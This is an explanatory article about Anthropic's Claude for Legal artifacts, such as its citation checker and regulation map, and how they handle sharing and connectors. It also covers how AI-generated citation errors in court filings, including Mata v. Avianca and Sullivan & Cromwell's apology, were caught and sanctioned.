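# Citation checking and regulation mapping in Anthropic's Claude for Legal

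## What Anthropic added to Claude for Legal in October 2026

On 28 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic added a gallery of ready-made interactive tools, which it calls artifacts, to Claude for Legal, the collection of software for lawyers it had launched in May. The artifacts run on Claude, Anthropic's large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to read documents, answer questions about them and write new ones. The launch post, *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026), names six artifacts. The citation checker, Cite check, compares the citations in a legal document with their sources and flags the ones that look wrong. The regulation map, Regulatory horizon scan, puts upcoming laws and rules on a timeline for a particular company.

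Lawyers did both jobs by hand long before there was software for them. A court brief cites earlier decisions, statutes and evidence so that the judge and the other side can look them up. Before filing, someone has to pull each source and check that the quotation matches, the page is right and the case supports the sentence that cites it. Lawyers call this a cite check, and it often falls to the most junior person on the team. A horizon scan surveys the laws and rules that legislatures and regulators are preparing. Companies that operate in many places need one because each place has its own rules and dates.

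### The six artifacts

Anthropic describes the same division of labour for all six: a legal professional supplies documents and sources, Claude makes a first pass, and a lawyer judges the result. The table also draws on Anthropic's product page, *Claude for legal teams*, for inputs and outputs. A "matter" is a case or other piece of legal work, and a "playbook" is a company's written list of the contract terms it wants, those it will accept and those it refuses.

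| Artifact | What the user supplies | What Claude produces |
|---|---|---|
| Cite check | A legal document and its sources | Flags on misquotations, wrong page numbers and sources that do not bear out the claim |
| Regulatory horizon scan | A description of the company's business and where it operates | A timeline of coming rules, ranked by impact, with links to the sources |
| Jurisdiction survey matrix | A legal question and the states or countries of interest | One table of answers, each with a link to the law behind it |
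| Matter board | Engagement letters, emails or spreadsheets | A board of open matters with each one's owner, next step and next deadline |
| Playbook deviation board | Contracts and the company's playbook | A mark on every clause that departs from the playbook, and a referral to whoever approves exceptions |
| Tabular review | A set of contracts and questions about them | A table of answers, each with a link to the exact wording |

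The gallery holds at least one more artifact, which Anthropic says takes in legal requests from the rest of a business. According to Anthropic's product page, colleagues ask in plain words, and the tool answers routine questions at once from guidance the lawyers have approved and sends the rest to the right lawyer. That page also displays six tools, but it includes the intake desk instead of the cite check.

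The artifacts differ a good deal in how much outside material they need. The playbook deviation board can work entirely from the company's own contracts and playbook. A cite check needs the decisions cited in the brief, which are in case-law databases, some of them behind subscriptions. A horizon scan needs material from legislatures and agencies everywhere the company does business. The usefulness of these last two tools depends heavily on which of those sources Claude can access.

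### Connectors, plugins and artifacts

On its own, a language model can use only what it learned in training and what the user gives it. A connector lets Claude read from an outside system, such as a case-law database or a document store, and in some cases write to it. Anthropic's connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections, so a software company can build a connector for its own product.

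The connectors listed in *Claude for the legal industry*, Anthropic's post accompanying the May launch, give Claude different kinds of access. The Everlaw connector lets Claude search, organise and retrieve documents in a litigation database. Datasite hosts the secure online rooms where companies share papers during a merger, and its connector also lets Claude set up folders and invite users. The Ironclad connector limits answers about a company's contracts to what the person asking already has permission to see.

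The research connectors matter most for citations. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, gives Claude access to its CourtListener collection, which has millions of US court opinions, along with dockets from PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system. Descrybe offers tools for finding a case by its citation, checking quoted language and seeing how later courts have treated the decision. Thomson Reuters connects Claude to CoCounsel Legal, its own AI assistant, which draws on the Westlaw research database and on KeyCite, a citator that shows whether later decisions or laws have undermined an authority. Lawyers need a citator because a case can be quoted and cited accurately but no longer be good law.

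A plugin is an installable bundle that adapts Claude to one kind of legal work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026) lists its contents as skills for Claude and connections to other legal software. Skills are Anthropic's term for reusable instructions that hold a team's playbooks and standards, so nobody has to retype them for each contract. Each of the plugins from May starts with a short interview in which the user describes the team's playbook, approval chain, risk tolerance and house style.

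An artifact is an interactive page or small application, such as a table or a tracker, that Claude builds and users can edit and share. An artifact can overlap with a plugin. With the Regulatory Legal plugin, Claude monitors regulatory developments, filters out those below a threshold the team has set, compares new rules with the company's existing policies and tracks deadlines for public comment. The horizon scan artifact shows much the same kind of information on a timeline that a colleague in finance could open without installing a plugin. Connectors can supply data to either the plugin or the artifact.

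Anthropic recommends that lawyers use the ordinary chat application for questions and research, and Claude Cowork for work on a whole matter across many files and programs. Claude also works inside Word, Outlook, Excel and PowerPoint, where lawyers already do much of their drafting.

### From one plugin to a gallery

Anthropic released its first legal plugin on 30 January 2026 and followed it with a round of partnerships on 24 February. At Anthropic's briefing that month on business agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), Thomson Reuters showed a version of CoCounsel that it had rebuilt with Anthropic's toolkit for making agents. After May, CoCounsel used Claude, and people working in Claude could also use CoCounsel.

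The large release came on 12 May, with 12 practice-area plugins and more than 20 connectors. Lerner (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Expansion Tests Legal Vendor Boundaries*, described it as a deeper push into the sector, aimed at law firms and companies' legal departments alike. Nine of the plugins match fields of practice:

- commercial contracts, corporate work, employment and privacy
- product launches, regulation and the governance of AI
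- intellectual property and litigation

The other three serve law students, law school clinics and people looking for skills that other lawyers have written. According to Quartz (2026), customers who already paid for Claude got all of it without a separate purchase. Anthropic also published the plugins and connectors as open source, so firms could rewrite them.

Anthropic said it went further because lawyers had taken to Cowork more keenly than any other group of office workers. This was the company's reading of its own usage figures, and it gave no numbers. According to Bloomberg Government, Anthropic, then valued at $380 billion, also wanted to sell legal technology directly as well as supply the models inside other companies' products. This creates an awkward relationship with Harvey, a company that sells an AI assistant for lawyers. Harvey builds on Claude and offers a connector to it,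 but now also competes with it for some of the same work.

Claude for Legal already had a plugin for tracking regulations in May, so the horizon scan is mostly a new form of an existing function. There was no plugin for checking citations. Anthropic's description of the litigation plugin includes legal holds (orders to preserve evidence), subpoenas, privilege logs and the drafting of briefs, but not checking what the briefs cite. A lawyer who wanted that in May could have pieced it together from the Descrybe or Thomson Reuters connectors. Cite check made it a named tool with its own button.

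Between the May launch and October, Anthropic added more than 60 legal connectors, including Bloomberg Law, the case-management system Filevine and the patent service Patlytics. It said it added the artifacts because legal teams had most often asked for simpler setup and easier ways to work with colleagues. The design fits those requests fairly well. An artifact opens on a worked example instead of starting with questions, as the May plugins do, and the user then swaps in real documents. A team can share the finished page with colleagues, clients or partners.

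Neither request was about accuracy, though accuracy was a concern across the whole market. Fortune (2026) began its coverage of the May launch with judges sanctioning lawyers, and bar associations issuing warnings, over briefs that cited cases invented by AI tools. Large firms kept buying AI anyway. A citation checker addresses that problem, whatever Anthropic's reason for building it, and lawyers are likely to judge it by whether it catches invented cases, however easy it is to set up.

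### What the law firms contributed

Foley & Lardner and Goodwin, two large American law firms, helped develop the new tools. On its product page, Anthropic credits legal departments, law firms and legal software companies together for their input, without saying what each contributed. That input could be anything from an hour of feedback to writing the rules a checker uses to decide that a source does not support a claim. The firms' involvement is a reason to think the tools address work that lawyers do, but it is weak evidence that the tools do that work accurately.

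The role of Freshfields, a London-based international firm, is much better documented, though it concerns a broader programme and not these artifacts. According to Goodman in the Law Society Gazette, the firm announced on 23 April that its 5,700 users already had access to Claude through its in-house AI platform. It would get early access to future Anthropic models, and the two organisations would jointly develop legal applications that they might eventually sell to other firms. Freshfields is also one of Anthropic's outside law firms, and part of the plan was to work out new ways of delivering legal services to Anthropic. The firm also works with Google. It had been working with Google Cloud for a year, and a member of its technology team described Google's Gemini as infrastructure at the firm.

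Anthropic also presents other lawyers as satisfied users. A partner at Holland & Knight wrote that the firm was using Claude in many litigation workflows and saw significant potential in it. Christopher Kercher, a trial lawyer who heads his firm's AI work, built a litigation platform on Claude for a real trial with almost no programming background. He advised treating the model like a new member of the case team who needs the chronology and key excerpts first. Anthropic selected these endorsements. Ten of the twelve on its product page had already appeared with the May launch, and none of the twelve is about the artifacts.

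### Public-interest funding and the ambassadors

Along with the gallery, Anthropic announced funding for public interest groups that build artifacts for access-to-justice work, which gets legal help to people who cannot afford a lawyer. It also announced funding for legal education programmes that teach future lawyers to build with Claude, and started a Legal Ambassadors Program so that legal professionals can learn from one another.

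The funding extends work from May, when Anthropic was already cooperating with the Free Law Project and the Justice Technology Association and offered steep discounts to qualifying legal aid clinics, public defenders and nonprofit legal services. Several of the May connectors serve people without a lawyer. Courtroom5 guides people who represent themselves in civil cases through case intake, deadlines and next steps in all 50 US states. Anthropic says they make up roughly 80% of civil litigants. BoardWise offers similar help to nurses, contractors and other licensed professionals who have to answer to a state board.

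In October 2026, Anthropic added money for groups to make their own tools. A legal aid office knows which forms its clients get wrong and which deadlines they miss, and an artifact is small enough for the office to build. Anthropic also stands to benefit commercially, since students who learn to build with Claude may well want it when they join a firm, and ambassadors who teach their peers also spread the product.

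### Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had all entered the same market by the time the artifacts appeared. Google announced Gemini Enterprise for Legal on 25 August. Kurian (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Enterprise for Legal*, argued on Google's behalf that a capable model falls far short of what legal work needs without skills, connections, agents and governance around it. Google released the product as a preview with no published price, according to TechRadar's *Google unveils Gemini AI plans specifically for legal and finance workers*. OpenAI followed on 17 September with Astra for Law, a version of its GPT-6 model for legal work, and 26 plugins from legal software companies, as Ambrogi (2026) reported in *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal* on the legal technology blog LawSites. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI запускає платформу штучного інтелекту,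 що зацікавило користувачів з юридичних фірм*, OpenAI's product pairs the model with an index of US case law, statutes and regulations, and selected law firms were to get it first. Microsoft released Copilot for Legal on 15 October, with more than 20 legal skills in Word and in a workspace that is also named Cowork. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant*, reviewed these three products and Anthropic's on LawSites and found that all four take essentially the same approach: they offer legal skills or agents, connectors to the specialist products lawyers already use, and the promise of getting more done without leaving the platform. Microsoft's advantage, in Ambrogi's view, is that lawyers already work in Word all day. Descrybe, Everlaw, Harvey, iManage, Legora, NetDocuments and Relativity all offer links to Claude, to OpenAI's products and to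 Copilot, so a firm can get much the same access to those systems from any of the three.

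## How a legal artifact is set up, connected and shared

Tabular review is the simplest legal artifact to follow because it can work from a set of contracts alone. The lawyer replaces the sample contracts with real ones or connects the system where the firm keeps them. Claude then fills in a table with a row for each contract and a column for each question, and links every answer. Anthropic says Claude also suggests questions and flags risky answers.

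### Three contracts and two questions

In an invented example, a café chain has three supplier contracts. Either side can end the cleaning contract at any time on 60 days' notice (clause 9), and the supplier cannot transfer it without the chain's consent (clause 14). The software contract renews every year unless the chain gives notice at least 90 days before the renewal date (clause 4), and the supplier may transfer it to anyone who buys its business (clause 11). Either side can end the freight contract on 30 days' notice (clause 6), and it has no clause about transfers.

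The chain's lawyer has two questions, and a correct table would look like this:

| Contract | How much notice must the chain give to leave? | Can the supplier transfer the contract without the chain's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 60 days, at any time (clause 9) | No (clause 14) |
| Software | 90 days before the yearly renewal date (clause 4) | Yes, to a buyer of its business (clause 11) |
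| Freight | 30 days, at any time (clause 6) | No clause on transfers |

The lawyer can check five of the six answers quickly by clicking through to the clause. The last one has no passage to link to. Its cell would look the same if Claude had overlooked a sentence about transfers in a schedule at the back, or if someone had uploaded the contract without its schedule. To rule these out, the lawyer has to search the whole freight contract. Even then the legal question stays open, because the law that governs the contract may have a default rule on transfers that isn't in the document. With 300 contracts instead of three, the table would save more time on the answers with links than on the gaps.

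If the lawyer adds a third column, on liability for example, Claude puts the new question to every agreement in the table.

### What the page stores and when it calls Claude

An artifact can keep data between visits. Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* describes personal storage, where each user sees only their own entries, and shared storage, where everyone who opens the artifact sees and works with the same data. Claude warns people that their data will be shared the first time they use an artifact with shared storage. Whoever builds the artifact decides which data goes where, so users may want to check before entering anything sensitive.

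By default, an artifact can store 100 MB of data or 25,000 records, whichever it reaches first. It can also hold up to 5,000 uploaded files, with a limit of 20 MB per file and 1 GB in total. Fifty scanned contracts at the maximum size would fill the gigabyte, and 5,000 files would fit only if they averaged about 200 KB. For a large review, it makes more sense to leave the contracts in the firm's document store and connect the artifact to it.

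An artifact can also call Claude while someone is using it. Reading an answer already in the table should not require a call, but adding a column does, because Claude has to go through the agreements again. Each user gives permission the first time an artifact needs to call Claude, and the usage counts against that user's own plan. If a colleague adds ten columns to a table of 300 contracts, the 3,000 new answers count against the colleague's plan, even if someone else built the table.

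### How it connects to other systems

The first time an artifact needs a connector, Claude shows the user which apps and individual tools it will use, and the user approves them or turns some off. The choice also applies to later uses of the same artifact. Artifacts can both read from and write to outside systems. For example, the café chain's lawyer could have one add the software contract's notice date to a calendar.

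Anthropic's *Share session output as artifacts* gives the most detailed technical account of how artifacts use connectors. It covers artifacts made in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, but the legal artifacts probably connect in much the same way, because the same administrator switch controls connector calls from Claude Code artifacts and from those that start in an ordinary conversation. When Claude publishes a page, it declares which connectors the page may call, and the page cannot call any others. Each call runs through the viewer's account, so if a colleague clicks a button that posts a message, the message goes out from the colleague's account. The page never receives anyone's login details, because Anthropic's site makes the call on its behalf.

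Two people can therefore open the same table and see different things. Someone without access to the firm's document store gets an error or an empty section in place of the live data. This protects confidential files, but not answers that Claude has already copied into shared storage. People who aren't allowed to open the freight contract could still read the table's answers about it. A firm with ethical walls between its teams would have to restrict access to the table as well as to the contracts.

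Anthropic doesn't let artifacts use connector tools that need a person's approval for every action. The other tools can act on an earlier approval. This is convenient for reading contracts but riskier when a tool can change them, so a lawyer who only wants a review table has good reason to turn off the tools that can make changes.

Administrators can add checks of their own. Since July 2026, for example, the Microsoft 365 connector has been able to send email and to create and update files in OneDrive and SharePoint. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, nobody in an organisation can use these functions until a Microsoft administrator consents to the wider permissions and a Claude administrator turns the functions on.

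### Versions, viewers and editors

In Claude Code, each change Claude publishes creates a new version of the page, and the owner can share either the latest version or an earlier one. A lawyer could keep showing the business side a table that someone has checked while Claude works on the next one. If two people edit at once, Claude Code rejects a change based on an out-of-date copy until Claude merges it into the newer version. This prevents one editor from accidentally overwriting another's work, but a person still has to decide which of two conflicting answers is right.

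A new artifact is private until its owner shares it. Anthropic's *Share artifacts* sets out three levels of access:

- People who can view may open the artifact and read its comments.
- Commenters may also add comments and download any files the artifact offers.
- Editors may also change the artifact. On plans for organisations they can invite other people too, including people from outside, and the owner gets a notification.

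An artifact can have up to 50 outside guests, invited by email. Guests need a Claude account, and unaccepted invitations expire after 30 days. Unlike colleagues, guests cannot use the parts of an artifact that rely on Claude or a connector, and even those with editing rights can upload only images and videos. A client of the café chain's law firm could read and comment on the table, but could not add a fourth contract as a PDF or run a new question. Anthropic promotes artifacts as a way to work with clients, but for now this mostly means letting clients read and mark them up.

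A link that anyone can open gives people outside the organisation even less access. They cannot see the comments, and they must sign in to Claude to read stored data. A contract table that keeps its answers in storage could look almost empty to someone who has not signed in.

### Plans and administrator settings

Pro, Max and Ultra are paid plans for individuals, and Team and Enterprise are for organisations. The differences matter most for sharing:

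| | Free | Pro, Max and Ultra | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an artifact in a chat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use connectors and store data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share with chosen colleagues or the whole organisation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Share with groups | No | No | No | Yes |
| Invite outsiders by email (in beta) | No | Yes | On by default | Off by default |
| Share by a link anyone can open | No | Yes | Off by default | Off by default |

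On the two organisational plans, an owner (the top level of administrator) can turn off artifacts entirely, or turn off only their connector calls or their public links. Enterprise administrators can also limit artifacts to certain roles. Since May 2026 they have been able to choose which connectors, and which tools within them, each role can use. For example, a firm could let paralegals search its document store but not save anything to it.

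Administrators can set separate retention periods for private and shared artifacts, and an audit log records when people publish, share or delete an artifact. If an artifact's creator leaves the organisation, the artifact stays shared until an owner stops sharing it or deletes it. This is useful for a table that a whole team relies on, but it also means that a forgotten artifact can stay shared.

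Anthropic announced on 24 November 2026 that users can turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps. AlternativeTo's *Claude artifacts can now install as Mac and Windows apps* (2026) reported that the apps have their own icon and window and can request permissions as broad as full access to the computer. A contract table would need far less access than that. The feature is in beta, and administrators on Team and Enterprise plans can control it.

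### Artifacts from before September 2026

Anthropic changed its artifacts twice in the weeks before the legal gallery opened, so trackers that legal teams had already built may follow older rules.

Artifacts that users made in Claude Cowork before 19 August 2026 are now "live artifacts". They still work, but nobody can edit them in place. Anthropic's *Use live artifacts in Claude Cowork* explains that to change one, the user has to republish it as a new artifact, and that anyone with the existing link then sees the new version.

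Artifacts from ordinary chats before 16 September are called "legacy artifacts" and have different sharing rules. On Team and Enterprise plans, anyone who can open a legacy artifact can also open the attachments and files in the chat where it was created. A lawyer who shares a summary table could therefore also share the contracts in that chat. Only the creator can stop sharing a legacy artifact. If the creator has left, the organisation has to add them back under the same email address or, on Enterprise plans, delete the original chat. Legacy artifacts can also store only text, up to 20 MB.

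Organisations that manage their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data or use its setup for American health records are an exception and stay on live artifacts. The owner can share these only within the organisation and cannot choose who there gets access, because anyone inside with the link can open them. These organisations therefore have less precise control over who internally sees a page than those with less strict data settings.

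### Contracts against a playbook, open matters and incoming requests

The playbook deviation board starts from the same material as tabular review, plus the company's playbook. Claude compares the contracts with the playbook clause by clause and marks each clause as standard, fallback (a second choice the company will accept), deviation or missing. The board shows the contract's wording next to the company's position. If the café chain's playbook required its consent to every transfer, Claude would mark the cleaning contract as standard, the software contract as a deviation and the freight contract as missing. A "missing" label is better than an empty cell, but Claude can apply it wrongly for the same reasons as before.

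Claude builds the matter board from the user's records. It sorts the matters by stage and flags hearings, expiring settlement offers and limitation dates (the last days on which someone can bring a claim). Mistakes are more serious here than in a contract table, because a client can lose a claim if the lawyer misses a limitation date. If the records don't include the email that moved a hearing, the board will show the old date with no sign that it is wrong. A firm would therefore be unwise to replace its existing deadline calendar with the board.

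The intake tool needs a list of which lawyer covers what, along with the legal team's approved guidance. Each request Claude passes to a lawyer has a status of on time, at risk, late or waiting on the requester. The tool sends routine answers straight to the requester, who is probably not a lawyer, whereas with the other artifacts a lawyer can review Claude's first pass before anyone relies on it. The legal team has checked the guidance in advance, but Claude decides which requests it fits, and a request can be misleading. For example, a salesperson may ask about signing "our usual" confidentiality agreement when the customer has rewritten it.

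### How an artifact differs from a plugin

A plugin changes how Claude handles requests, and an artifact is a page that keeps the results. With a contract-review plugin, the café chain's lawyer could ask Claude to check the freight contract and get an answer in the conversation. The playbook board keeps that answer with those for the other two contracts, so colleagues can still find it next month.

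Plugins and artifacts also carry different risks. A malicious plugin could misdirect Claude's work because Claude follows the plugin's instructions. Since August 2026, Enterprise customers have been able to turn on automatic scanning of plugins and skills from outside. Anthropic advises people to open artifacts only from someone they trust, and to treat someone else's artifact like a file from an unknown sender.

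### Where the design breaks

A table can go out of date without looking different. Suppose the café chain and the freight company agree to extend the notice period from 30 days to 45, and someone saves the signed amendment in the document store. A page with a connector can fetch fresh data every time it loads, though it may briefly show older results saved by the browser. But the "30 days" in the table is an answer Claude wrote after reading the original contract. If the page has stored that answer, it stays at 30 until Claude reads the documents again. Anthropic's dashboard template, Claude Data, shows when each chart was last refreshed, and a similar date on every row of a contract table would help.

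A source link can seem to confirm a mistake. Suppose the cleaning contract also gives the supplier 30 days to put right any poor work. If Claude mistook this for the notice period, the table would show "30 days" and the link would open on a sentence containing "30 days", so a lawyer checking in a hurry could miss the error. The lawyer has to read enough of the clause to see what the 30 days are for. Amendments cause similar trouble, because the link can lead to the right clause in a contract that the parties have since changed.

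Editing the template can do damage even when Claude makes no mistake. Someone might shorten the long first column heading to "Notice period", and the answers would become 60 days, 90 days and 30 days. All three numbers are in the contracts and all three links work, but a manager would reasonably conclude that the chain can leave the software contract 90 days from now, when it can leave only at the yearly renewal. If the chain missed the notice deadline by one day, it would be tied in for the remaining 89 days plus another full year, or almost 15 months. Any editor can make a change like this, and people with the page open see it as soon as Claude publishes the new version. The owner can keep viewers on a version that a lawyer has checked, but corrections then have to wait for the lawyer too.

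## Citation errors in court filings and who answers for them

A mistake in a court brief goes to a judge and to an opposing lawyer who has every reason to look for it, while one in a contract table usually stays inside the company until someone acts on it. Citations are quick to check because they follow a fixed form.

### The parts of a citation

US District Judge P. Kevin Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 decision about invented cases, relied on an earlier ruling that courts may punish lawyers for misrepresenting facts or making frivolous arguments. The citation, with the company's name slightly shortened, was:

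*Muhammad v. Walmart Stores East*, 732 F.3d 104, 108 (2d Cir. 2013)

| Part | What it means |
|---|---|
| *Muhammad v. Walmart Stores East* | The case name, made up of the two sides |
| 732 | The volume |
| F.3d | The reporter, here the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts |
| 104 | The page where the decision begins |
| 108 | The pinpoint, the page with the passage relied on |
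| 2d Cir. | The court, here the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which includes New York |
| 2013 | The year of the decision |

A court's rank and location affect whether a judge must follow its decisions. Castel, a trial judge in Manhattan, has to follow the Second Circuit's decisions but not those of appeals courts elsewhere, though he may find them persuasive. Many decisions never appear in a printed reporter, so lawyers cite them by a database number. For example, "2022 WL 17985951, at *7" refers to page 7 of a document on Westlaw.

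A reader can also check the parts of a citation against one another, since the volume and page should lead to a case with the right name. One of the invented cases in *Mata* was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly at 925 F.3d 1339. That page is actually part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision by a different court.

### Six kinds of error

The examples below come from Castel's opinion and from *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), a letter in which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to a bankruptcy judge and lists corrections.

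| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| An authority that does not exist | *Varghese*, which ChatGPT made up |
| A real case with wrong details | *In re Hector Dao*, a 2024 bankruptcy case, with the year given as 2021 |
| An altered or invented quotation | A sentence quoting the Bankruptcy Code as allowing relief "on an ex parte basis" (without hearing the other side), which Sullivan & Cromwell later deleted |
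| A wrong pinpoint | Page 33 of a decision instead of page 36 |
| A real source that does not support the claim | *In re Rimstat*, a decision about punishing lawyers for misconduct, as support for a point about how bankruptcy pauses other lawsuits |
| An authority since overruled or set aside | A decision that a higher court had vacated, which was a New York lawyer's only support for an argument in 1993 |

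Lawyers made all of these errors before AI, although Castel called the filing of fake opinions unprecedented. Some are much easier to find than others. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recommends using a free lookup to catch cases that do not exist and a citator to catch those that are no longer good law. Hicks writes that someone has to read a case carefully to find out whether it supports the point it is cited for. Anthropic intends Cite check to flag unsupported claims too.

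Correcting one kind of citation error can leave another in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. The new version removed the quotation marks but still described the cases wrongly, so a checker that looked only for misquotations would have passed it.

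### What the Charlotin database counts

The most widely used count of AI-related errors is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database founded by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. It tracks court decisions worldwide in cases where AI produced invented citations or other false material. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

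Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side is normally not enough, though Charlotin includes some cases of alleged but unconfirmed AI use. The cases come from tips, targeted searches and automated extraction.

The total can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI over the same period. It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, that a lawyer corrected before the judge wrote anything, or that a judge chose to ignore. It counts decisions rather than errors, so *Mata* is a single entry, even though Charlotin lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases under it.

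Comparisons between countries are weak too. The legal AI company Vaquill found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in mid-October were American. Charlotin told Robert that coverage of the United States is particularly strong because its court records are easier to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), reached 100 cases in October, but that count includes suspected cases.

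Robert reports falling quarterly numbers in 2026, with 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, but part of the recent drop may reflect delays in finding cases. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and late November, more than the 117 cases from the quarter so far, so some of the additions were probably older decisions found late. A fall in invented cases is also weak evidence of a fall in misdescribed ones, which are harder for a court to spot.

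Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. That view deserves some weight because Charlotin also developed a citation checker, PelAIkan, and would gain more by calling the problem large. But the database is not enough to determine whether the view is correct.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. His firm worked mainly in state courts, and its research subscription gave limited access to federal decisions. Schwartz asked ChatGPT, which he believed was a kind of "super search engine", for supporting cases, and it invented them.

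Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cited cases.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. On 25 April LoDuca filed the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Some of the defects were obvious to a reader. The *Varghese* opinion begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint by a different man about an overbooked flight. Schwartz had by then searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and told the court nothing. He did not admit until 25 May that the cases came from ChatGPT.

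The main error was citing nonexistent authorities, with invented quotations. Nearly all of the real cases in the brief also failed to support the points they were cited for. Two human checks failed because LoDuca signed the brief without checking the law and Schwartz did the right search but ignored the result.

Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca raised the problem.

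### A citation that Claude formatted

In 2025 the music publishers suing Anthropic found an error in a filing by the company's lawyers at Latham & Watkins. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, had given written testimony about the margin of error for a sample. A footnote cited an article called "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data", attributed to Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Anthropic's attorney from Latham*, 2025), but no such article existed.

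The publishers' lawyer raised it at a hearing on 13 May and asked the judge to question Chen on the spot. Judge Susan van Keulen declined and ordered Anthropic to respond in writing, according to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?*

A Latham associate, Ivana Dukanovic (2025), gave the explanation in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. A colleague had used Google to find a real article by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. It also introduced wording errors into two other citations.

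The citation pointed to a real source but gave the wrong details. The Latham team checked it more thoroughly than anyone checked the citations in *Mata*. They opened the link, read the article, confirmed that it supported Chen and corrected the volume and page numbers. Nobody made the easier check of comparing the title and authors in the footnote with those on the article, possibly because people do not expect a formatting step to change a name.

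The two sides also disagreed about whether the article supported Chen's proposed 25% margin of error. Dukanovic called the figure consistent with the article, which suggests a range of 10% to 50%. Concord Music (2025), one of the publishers, objected the next day that the article gives that range and not Chen's figure. The figure falls within the range, but the article supports it only as one acceptable choice among many.

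Dukanovic described the error as an honest citation mistake. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge van Keulen called it "a very serious and grave issue" and sharply distinguished a missed citation from an AI hallucination. Later that month the judge struck the paragraph of Chen's testimony that the footnote supported.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's apology

On 9 April 2026 the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the US bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings on behalf of the liquidators, who wanted the court to protect the company's assets. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek (2026).

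Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring practice, apologised to Chief Judge Martin Glenn on 18 April. A list attached to the apology corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion. Four of those paragraphs had wrong page references to one decision, *In re BYJU's Alpha*. Elsewhere in the list, the firm replaced a quotation from an appeals court with different words. Dietderich attributed some of the errors to AI and others at least partly to manual mistakes, but did not identify which were which. The re-review also found minor errors in the firm's other filings in the case, which Dietderich did not attribute to AI.

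Here too, two checks failed. Lawyers at the firm could use AI only after completing two training modules, which told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to check every AI answer and citation independently, but the people who prepared the motion did not follow it. The firm's general citation review, which applies whether or not AI is used, then missed the errors. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) describes the firm as one of Wall Street's most prestigious. A lack of resources is therefore unlikely to explain the errors.

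Opposing lawyers found the errors in all three cases. Their review is a poor safeguard, especially for a motion like this one, which asked for some orders before the other side had notice. If the judge had granted those orders immediately, the court would have acted on the citations before opposing lawyers had read them.

### Who answers under the American rules

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes whoever presents a document to the court responsible for it. By signing or filing the document, a lawyer, or a party without one, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing the law. Anyone who keeps relying on the document later makes the same certification, so a lawyer who learns that a cited case is fake cannot simply leave it in the brief. A firm normally shares responsibility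 for a violation by one of its partners, associates or employees.

Under Rule 11, a lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct a filing after the other side asks for sanctions. After that, the court can punish unreasonable conduct even if it was honest. When a judge raises sanctions without being asked, as Castel did, courts in the Second Circuit require bad faith. Castel wrote that sloppy research alone would have been merely unreasonable. A lawyer who misses an error despite a real check and corrects it at once is therefore in a much stronger position than Schwartz was.

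State conduct rules add a duty of candour. New York's Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court, and from leaving an important false statement uncorrected. The duty of competence applies even when the lawyer did not know the statement was false.

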